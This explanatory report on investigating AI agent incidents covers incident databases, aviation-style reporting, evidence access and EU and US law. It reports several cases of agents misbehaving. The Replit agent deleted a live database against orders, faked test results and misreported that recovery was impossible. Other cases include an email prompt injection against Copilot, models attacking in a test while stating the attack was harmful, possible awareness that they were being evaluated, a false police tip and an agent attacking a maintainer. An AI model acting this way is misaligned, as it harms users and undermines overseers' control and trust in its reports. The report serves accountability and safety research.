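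These results support Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5's statements were a poor guide to its actions, but they are less reassuring about its successors. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the exception, Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it recognised that its alignment was being tested. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it too often noticed that it was in a simulation.

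AISI's check was not fully independent either. AISI had run the exercise in which the incident happened and worked closely with Anthropic during the investigation, though each published its own analysis.

METR is conducting an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic agreed to give it wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings as of 5 December 2026. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a review.

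According to The Decoder, METR has argued that such investigations should establish the "motives" behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic searched its training data, but this left much of the second question unanswered.

METR published two other documents on Anthropic in the autumn, separate from the incident investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions. Redactions on that scale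 in the incident investigation would prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning.

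## What incident databases record and omit

Few agent incidents get an investigation like Anthropic's. If an incident becomes public, the lasting record is often a short database entry based on news stories. These entries help researchers find cases, but they seldom contain enough evidence to explain one.

### The main collections

| Collection | Where entries come from | Main fields | Place for a version |
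|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Anyone can submit a public source, and editors write the entry | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, implicated systems | No separate field |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software collects news stories | Country, industry, type of harm, who was affected, the system's task | No separate field |
| AIAAIC Repository | Editors and volunteers work from public reports | Description, year, country, sector, operator | No separate field |
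| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Researchers and volunteers report weaknesses and failures | Affected model, dataset or system, and type of problem | Only as part of a name |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations submit accounts in confidence | Anonymised descriptions, which MITRE shares with participants | Outsiders cannot see the records |

AIID's editors save each submitted source as a report, then create or update a numbered entry for the event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check that a source describes a specific event, that the event involved real or narrowly avoided harm, and that the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without AI. Editors do not investigate whether an allegation is true, which is why many titles contain "reportedly". A description is usually about 500 characters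 long.

If a source gives a model's version, an editor can enter it in the field for implicated systems, but the guide does not call for it. The guide does warn researchers that a product may change substantially under the same brand name.

Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, according to its home page. The number of separate incidents may be lower, because editors sometimes merge duplicates.

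AIID's rules also exclude many events that would interest an investigator. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The $400 refund usually would not qualify if the shop's own approval limit had blocked it, but it could if a bank clerk had happened to notice it and stopped it. The database therefore contains little evidence about which safeguards work.

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, more than ten times AIID's highest number. AI writes the summaries, chooses the categories and explains each choice. Its scope is also much wider. One entry from 2 December is titled "Elon Musk Warns of Existential AI Risks to Humanity", and the software classified the warning as a hazard. Another with the same date concerns the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to in 2025 over pirated books,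 so an investigator cannot assume that an entry's date is the date of the event.

AIAAIC covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of incident collections, found that AIAAIC recorded only the year of an event, while AIID recorded beginning and end dates. The year alone would not show which version of the refund tool was in use, because the tool went through versions 3, 4 and 5 in a single month.

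### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the running system. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The case received wide coverage, so it is a good test of what a database entry can contain. The table compares the AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 1152* with the information an investigator would need.

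| Subject | Present in the entry | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Deletion during a code freeze, dated 18 July 2025 | The time of each command |
| People and companies | Replit, SaaStr, Lemkin and the affected users | The provider of the underlying model |
| Instructions | A statement that the agent had repeated orders not to make changes | The wording of those orders, and the system prompt |
| Versions | The name "Replit AI agent" | The versions of the model, scaffolding and tools |
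| Actions | Destructive commands, false test results and invented data | The commands and the results they returned |
| Reasoning | Nothing | Reasoning traces and complete contexts |
| Permissions | Nothing | The agent's access rights to the database |
| Effects | Data loss and a delayed recovery | The state of the database and its backups |
| Evidence | Five news stories | Logs, settings and Replit's internal findings |

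Several explanations fit the entry. The scaffolding may have dropped Lemkin's instructions from a long conversation before the model acted. The model may have received the instructions and acted against them. The freeze may also have existed only as text, with no permission rule to stop the agent from changing the database. The saved contexts would help distinguish the first two explanations, and the access settings would settle the third.

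AIID's software classified the cause of the deletion as a lack of capability or robustness and named AI as the main responsible entity. The entry contains no evidence that the model's behaviour mattered more than the decision to give it access to live data. One attached headline quotes the agent admitting a "catastrophic error in judgment", but the agent wrote that after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

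The public accounts also disagree about the damage. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the data loss permanent. AIID's entry states that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, which delayed recovery. If so, at least some of the data was not permanently lost. Replit's backup records could resolve this, but neither entry includes them.

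*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that editors cannot avoid uncertainty about causes and technical details. Better editing would help with the contradictions in the Replit case, but editors would still lack the logs that Replit never published.

### EchoLeak

The company that fixed a flaw usually issues the security advisory. It knows far more than a journalist does, but its advisory can still leave out most of the evidence about cause. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit by email. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious email and failed to stop confidential data from leaving.

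They could not establish how those filters worked, which wordings would get past them or what Microsoft changed in its patch. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the patch blocks this whole type of attack or only the emails that researchers reported, and makers of similar assistants cannot easily tell whether their own filters have the same weakness.

Microsoft had a good reason to withhold a working malicious email, since it could help attackers target other products. That reason is weaker for a description of the patch or the dates when it reached customers.

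EchoLeak would probably not count as an incident in AIID, because AIID's guide generally treats a vulnerability as an "issue" unless someone has exploited it or come close to causing harm.

### What CVE records can and cannot do for agents

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a system that gives each publicly known security flaw a single identifier. A CVE record names the affected product and often gives a range of versions, such as "from 4.0 up to, but not including, 5.0". A company can compare that range with a list of its installed software. An investigator could compare it with a record of the versions an agent used over time, to check whether the agent was running an affected version on the day of an incident.

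This works well for the ordinary software in an agent. Every user of postmark-mcp, for instance, could learn from a record that the malicious code arrived in version 1.0.16. It works less well for hosted services. Customers don't install Microsoft's Copilot themselves, so they have no version number to check against the EchoLeak record. They would need to know when the fix reached their own accounts.

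Agents also fail because of how their parts combine. The $400 refund, for example, may have depended on both the new tool and the higher limit. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE records, can already specify that a flaw affects one product only when it runs with another. But an agent with six parts, each available in ten versions, has a million possible combinations. Nobody could test them all, so a useful record would have to describe the condition that makes a combination dangerous, such as "returns dates in a format that the model may misread".

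A version range also implies that each version is either affected or safe. In the shop's reruns, the agent sometimes paid under both versions of the tool, but more often under version 4. A record of this kind of fault would need to include the failure rates and the test conditions. The CVE system covers security flaws, so an ambiguous date that no attacker exploited would not normally qualify for an identifier.

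### Near misses and accidents in aviation

Aviation separates reports of close calls from investigations of accidents. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report close calls confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes identifying details before sharing reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

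After an aircraft accident, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board examine the wreckage, the maintenance records and the flight recorders, which store the aircraft's movements and the sound in the cockpit. They publish their findings on the probable cause and leave legal liability to the courts.

| Feature of aviation | How well it would suit agents |
|---|---|
| Confidential reports of near misses | Well: the shop could report a blocked refund without naming the customer |
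| Independent accident investigation | Well for serious harm, but small failures are too numerous to investigate individually |
| Flight recorders | Partly: scaffolding can save contexts and tool calls, but these may contain private conversations, and no common standard requires them |
| Records of every replaced part | Poorly at present: a supplier may change a hosted model or tool without telling the operator |
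| Approval of the complete design | Poorly: an operator can combine parts that no supplier has tested together |

An airliner also contains parts from many suppliers, but its manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that the whole design is safe, and the airline must document later changes. The shop assembled its agent from one company's model, another's refund tool and its own prompt. If only the model provider filed a report on the $400 payment, the report could omit the tool's date format because the provider might never have known about it.

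*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers several design choices separately, including whether a regulator should run the system and which reports should be mandatory. A reporting system for AI could therefore adopt aviation's confidential channel without copying the rest of aviation's system. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also take healthcare and transport as models in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They argue that many risks depend on context and may appear only after release, so testing before release cannot replace reports from actual use.

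### Why counts are not failure rates

The number of entries about an agent depends on how much people use it, how often it fails and how many failures reach the database:

entries ≈ *N* × *p* × *q*

An agent's expected number of database entries is the number of tasks it performs, multiplied by the chance that a task fails harmfully and the chance that such a failure gets an entry. Suppose one agent performs ten million tasks, fails harmfully in one of every 100,000, and has 20% of those failures recorded. It will have about 20 entries. A second agent performs 500,000 tasks, fails harmfully in one of every 10,000, and has 10% of those failures recorded, so it will have about five. The first agent has four times as many entries but only a tenth of the failure rate.

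Incident databases have no measure of agent use equivalent to airlines' counts of flights and hours flown. According to the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could happen because journalists wrote more about other AI subjects, even if agents were failing more often.

The editors' interests also affect the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 entries that AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and searched local coverage for earlier cases. The search recorded incidents that foreign media had missed, but the resulting count does not show whether Kosovo has more incidents than its neighbours.

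Atherton placed 11 of the 148 entries in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Several agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off and went into the next batch. A graph of entries by quarter would therefore partly show when editors processed the incidents.

### Missing versions and shared causes

Suppose ten shops report wrong refunds, and each entry describes the system only as a "customer-service agent". The entries would look like ten separate mistakes, perhaps by ten different models. If eight of them also listed version 4 of the same refund tool, a reader would have good reason to examine that tool.

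The reader would still need usage data. If version 4 handled 80% of all refunds, one would expect it to account for eight out of ten reports even if it failed no more often than the other versions. If it handled only 20%, its reported failure rate would be 16 times that of the other versions combined. Differences in reporting could explain part of that gap, but the gap would still justify a test.

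AIID links separate events as "variants" when they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. When editors do not know which system was involved, the guide advises a looser link. This is a sensible precaution, but incomplete entries are then not linked as variants even when they have the same cause.

Some incident reports do not even name the model. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer who had closed its proposed change to the software library Matplotlib. According to AI Incident Database's *Open-source maintainers*, nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of cases found on the public internet, marks a case from October 2026 "Model and operator unknown". Epoch AI, a research organisation, left model names out of its report on agents that had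 attempted to exploit its website because it had not verified which models were involved and did not want to blame the wrong one.

Broad categories can link incidents that have different causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle. One followed unexpected braking and the other followed a misidentified stop sign, but a database might file both as collisions with the same technical cause.

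### Reporting on open models

Reports from large AI companies will miss many incidents that involve open models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer of such a model does not see what users do with it. Matias and Zhang wrote an October memo on this gap in response to a New York law on the most expensive models, and they summarise it in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026).

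They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of an agent's risk, and that rules should also depend on how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. As evidence that smaller models matter, they cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, which showed that AI models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between devices) and adapt its strategy as it spread.

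Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy an agent. In the refund case, the shop, the tool's vendor and the model provider could each report the versions they know. An operator running an open model could identify it more precisely by hashing the exact file it used. The proposal would help less with a deliberate attack, because the operator would be the attacker and the victim might not know which model was involved.

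The memo also warns that there are no agreed standards for incident reports or for the analysis that follows. It recommends making reports easier to file and documenting conflicts of interest, partly because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

Its most contentious argument is that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise the problem. Mythos 5's unreliable statements about its own run offer some support for this, but a model can give an inaccurate account without trying to deceive, and investigators can test causes without relying on that account.

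### Confidential or public reports

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the main argument for keeping incident reports confidential. A candid report may reveal what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers already knew. Other developers could use that information to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it against the company.

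Hoefer gives an example of how disclosing an incident can expose a company to criticism. During testing in July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Such criticism may discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. The complaint was also reasonable, and the police could make it only because they had the dates.

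Confidentiality is most useful for near misses, which a company can often keep to itself. Hoefer reports that US security and standards agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that includes channels for sharing near misses. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. It excludes cases where an attacker's instructions are the primary cause, so it would not cover EchoLeak. It probably would not cover the $400 refund either, because the payment was within the agent's limit.

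A confidential system is hard for outsiders to assess. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a mechanism built to do all three may do them badly. By that reasoning, a private exchange between companies should not replace reports to the public or to an investigator.

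GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends a trial of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Without the investigations, a company could gain protection for an account that nobody had checked.

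Reports could also have a public part and a confidential part. Only investigators would see the contexts, reasoning traces and working attacks. The public part would list the harm, the dates and the version of each component. Versions reveal little about customers. If several public entries listed version 4 of the refund tool, its vendor could warn other shops without anyone publishing a customer's conversation.

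## Who can obtain the evidence and who must answer

Splitting a report into public and confidential parts helps investigators only if somebody gives them the confidential part. A company that trained a model can examine its weights, while a regulator may begin with a few screenshots. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. The model's owner usually has this.
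- Grey-box access covers the running agent's logs, prompts, documents, tool records and settings, but not the weights or training data. A company that builds its agent on another company's model usually has this.
- Black-box access covers only the agent's inputs, outputs and timing. An outside regulator usually starts here.

Real access is often patchier. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or logs but no system prompt.

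### One agent, three investigations

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, an advisory firm runs a financial assistant on another company's model. The assistant can search a collection of documents and carry out transactions, subject to policy checks. After several weeks of steering clients towards a fraudulent product, it makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document, instructions hidden in the input, a model update or weak controls on the transaction tool.

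| | Model provider | Advisory firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Evidence | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Logs, prompts, customer history, documents, tool calls and policy checks | Reported outputs, and whatever the firm supplies |
| Finding | Poisoned training examples led to the steering | A suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | The agent's behaviour was systematically harmful, for unknown reasons |
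| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

The firm's finding makes it unlikely that the document is the whole explanation, though it does not identify the cause. The policy checks ran as configured and the transaction still went through, so the rules themselves may have been too loose. The regulator reaches its finding by building a substitute model that imitates the agent, but the substitute cannot show whether the fault lay in the original model or in its input.

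Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels rather than measuring them. They warn that methods such as training-data attribution give indications, not proof, and they have not tested their procedure on a set of real investigations. Good access does not make an investigator impartial, since the provider, which has the best evidence, may also have the most to lose. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still revised its explanation of its 2026 incidents.

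The clients who lost money have less evidence than any of the three investigators, perhaps only their conversations and account statements. The provider keeps the weights, and the context is lost unless the firm saved it. The evidence is uneven, so the firm's final report in the example gives a separate confidence level for each claim: high for the poisoned training data, medium for how the firm's own system contributed, and low for what outsiders observed, because the model has since changed.

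### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Legal duties can give investigators evidence that companies would not volunteer. The EU's AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. The Act's "deployer" is an organisation that uses such a system in its work. Its "provider", called the "system provider" below, is the company that puts the complete system on the market under its own name. This may not be the company that trained the model.

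The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties in July. In the first three rows, the earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later date to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
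| 19 | System providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers must do the same, and must report serious incidents to the system provider first, then to the authorities | The same dates |
| 73 | System providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |

The July regulation did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It therefore probably binds few companies yet, if any. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the July changes, notes that the European Commission had still not published final guidance on Article 73 reports.

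Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Companies may disagree about whether replacing the model behind an alias counts as such a change, but a version record would at least show when the model was replaced.

The advisory firm in the example files a serious-incident report. A real firm might not have to, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not investment advice in general. The $400 refund would almost certainly fall outside these rules.

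Even a company that complies with Article 12 of the EU AI Act may not save enough data to reconstruct a run. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it does not specify whether the logs must include complete contexts or the versions of the model and tools.

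The retention duties also cover only logs under a company's control, as the European Commission's *Article 26* explains for deployers. If the model provider's server adds a system message that the deployer never receives, the deployer has no duty to keep it. The model provider has no such duty under Article 19 either, unless it is also the system provider.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives system providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they or the deployer become aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The system provider must then investigate and tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would not clearly stop a separate model company from retiring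 the old model in the meantime.

The July regulation also gave new powers to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act. The office can order a company to explain its system, provide access to it and keep relevant data, and can fine a company that disobeys. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. In those cases the office can demand more than black-box access. A national authority would oversee the advisory firm's assistant, because different companies made the model and the system.

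### Incidents involving the most capable models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has separately required companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way to meet this duty. Under its Commitment 9, a company sends its first report within:

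- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, and the company keeps its documentation for at least five years. Reports should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Ezell and colleagues, commenting on a draft of the code, pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to use. The Commission has since issued a reporting template.

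Another commitment in the code requires companies to assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These assignments help investigators find the right people to question.

California and New York also regulate the largest developers:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
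|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Threshold for "large" developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
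| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53's incident reports cover a narrow set of events. They include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The wrong refund and the fraudulent investment advice would not normally qualify. Neither state's law requires an ordinary business to save the contexts its agent receives.

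### When a defective agent injures someone

Incident reporting does not provide compensation, but the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), lets people claim it from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put it into national law by that date, but some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet submitted its bill to parliament.

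The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that did not exist when the product went on sale, unless the defect came from an update, or from a missing security update, while the software was under their control. A vendor that replaces the model in a household agent could therefore be liable for a defect in the new model.

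The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so the advisory firm's clients could not use it to recover their money. The shop could not use it either, because only individuals can claim, not companies.

For these losses, claimants must rely on a contract or on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with an MEP. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

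#### An agent with no records

Suppose someone buys a new agent in January 2027 to organise files on their home computer, it deletes ten years of family photographs, and the vendor has no transcript. As Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains, the buyer must still prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

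The reason for the missing transcript affects what happens next:

| Reason | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The vendor has the transcript but disobeys the order | The court presumes that the agent was defective |
| The law required the agent to be able to keep logs, but it could not | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to protect against this kind of harm |
| No law required logs and the vendor never kept any | There is no automatic presumption, because vendors have to disclose only the evidence they have |
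| The vendor deleted the transcript after the complaint | National rules on destroyed evidence apply, and a court may treat the deletion as a refusal to disclose |

In the third case, the buyer has other options. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, and deleting photographs when asked to sort them could count as such a malfunction. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the buyer shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

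The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, but it may need the missing transcript to do so. A complete transcript might show that the buyer had told the agent to delete the folder. If the vendor still had the context and the model version, it could also test by counterfactual replay whether the alleged defect made any difference.

US federal courts pay more attention to intent. If a party carelessly loses electronic records it should have preserved for a lawsuit, a judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them.

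Incomplete records can still be useful evidence. A partial log showing a delete command is good evidence that the agent issued one. The lack of a user instruction in the log is much weaker evidence that the user gave none, unless the vendor can show that the recorder normally captured every message and was working that day.

### Dividing responsibility

Several parties may share responsibility for an agent's failure. In the refund case, they could have to answer for different decisions:

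| Party | What it controls | What it might have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model versions and documentation | Failing to warn customers of a known tendency to misread dates |
| Tool or scaffolding supplier | The data the model receives and how its actions run | Introducing an ambiguous date format without notice |
| Deployer | The prompt, permissions, choice of tools and monitoring | Installing version 4 untested and raising the limit the next day |
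| User | The request, and any information or permissions they supply | Lying about the order date, if the customer did so |

If several companies are liable for the same injury under the Product Liability Directive, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The developer of a defective model could be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the company that sells the agent. ActuIA notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable even if it was not at fault. The companies can then dispute who should bear the cost, and a company with poor records may struggle to recover money from the others.

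Under the directive, companies cannot use a contract to escape their liability to injured people. They have more freedom over financial losses and how they divide costs among themselves. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA. Suppose the refund tool costs the shop $50 a month, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the tool's date format leads to ten wrong refunds of $400, the shop loses $4,000 but can recover at most $600, even with perfect evidence.

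Contracts can also provide access to evidence. When the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs. Most suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to reflect the amended article in their supplier and reseller contracts.

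Article 25 is mainly about complying with the Act, so an operator should also ask for terms that would help after an incident, such as notice of model and tool changes, a promise to suspend log deletion on request, and temporary access to retired versions. A small operator has little power to negotiate these terms with a large model provider, which is one reason to put some of them into law.

### Should the law require more records?

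People harmed by an agent usually cannot create the missing records themselves, and by the time they complain it may be too late for anyone else to do so. A legal minimum for record-keeping would also stop careful companies from losing out to competitors that save money by recording nothing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that regulation already pushes companies to keep records, but that making good records cheap and automatic is harder.

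Organisational work may cost more than storage. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company would have to fix this for each agent, including low-risk agents that only summarise meetings.

Trade secrets and privacy are stronger objections to keeping complete contexts, because these can reveal a company's prompts and methods as well as its customers' messages. Courts can limit who sees trade secrets, but their orders do not prevent the theft of stored contexts. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to change the six-month minimum retention period.

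Liability can also discourage companies from keeping records. A vendor that voluntarily saves every transcript may have to give a court the one that proves the claim against it, while a competitor with no transcripts has nothing to disclose. The presumptions in the Product Liability Directive reduce the advantage of not keeping records but do not remove it, especially for agents that no law requires to keep logs. However, companies also need records to fix faults, defend themselves and recover money from suppliers.

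The law could require what the shop might do voluntarily, which is to keep version records for a long time and complete contexts for a shorter period. It could also require companies to keep logs of consequential actions, such as payments and deletions, for as long as version records, and to stop deleting contexts as soon as someone reports harm. The duty to stop deleting would have to bind the model provider as well as the deployer. Otherwise, the provider could delete the only full copy of the context while the deployer preserved its own logs.
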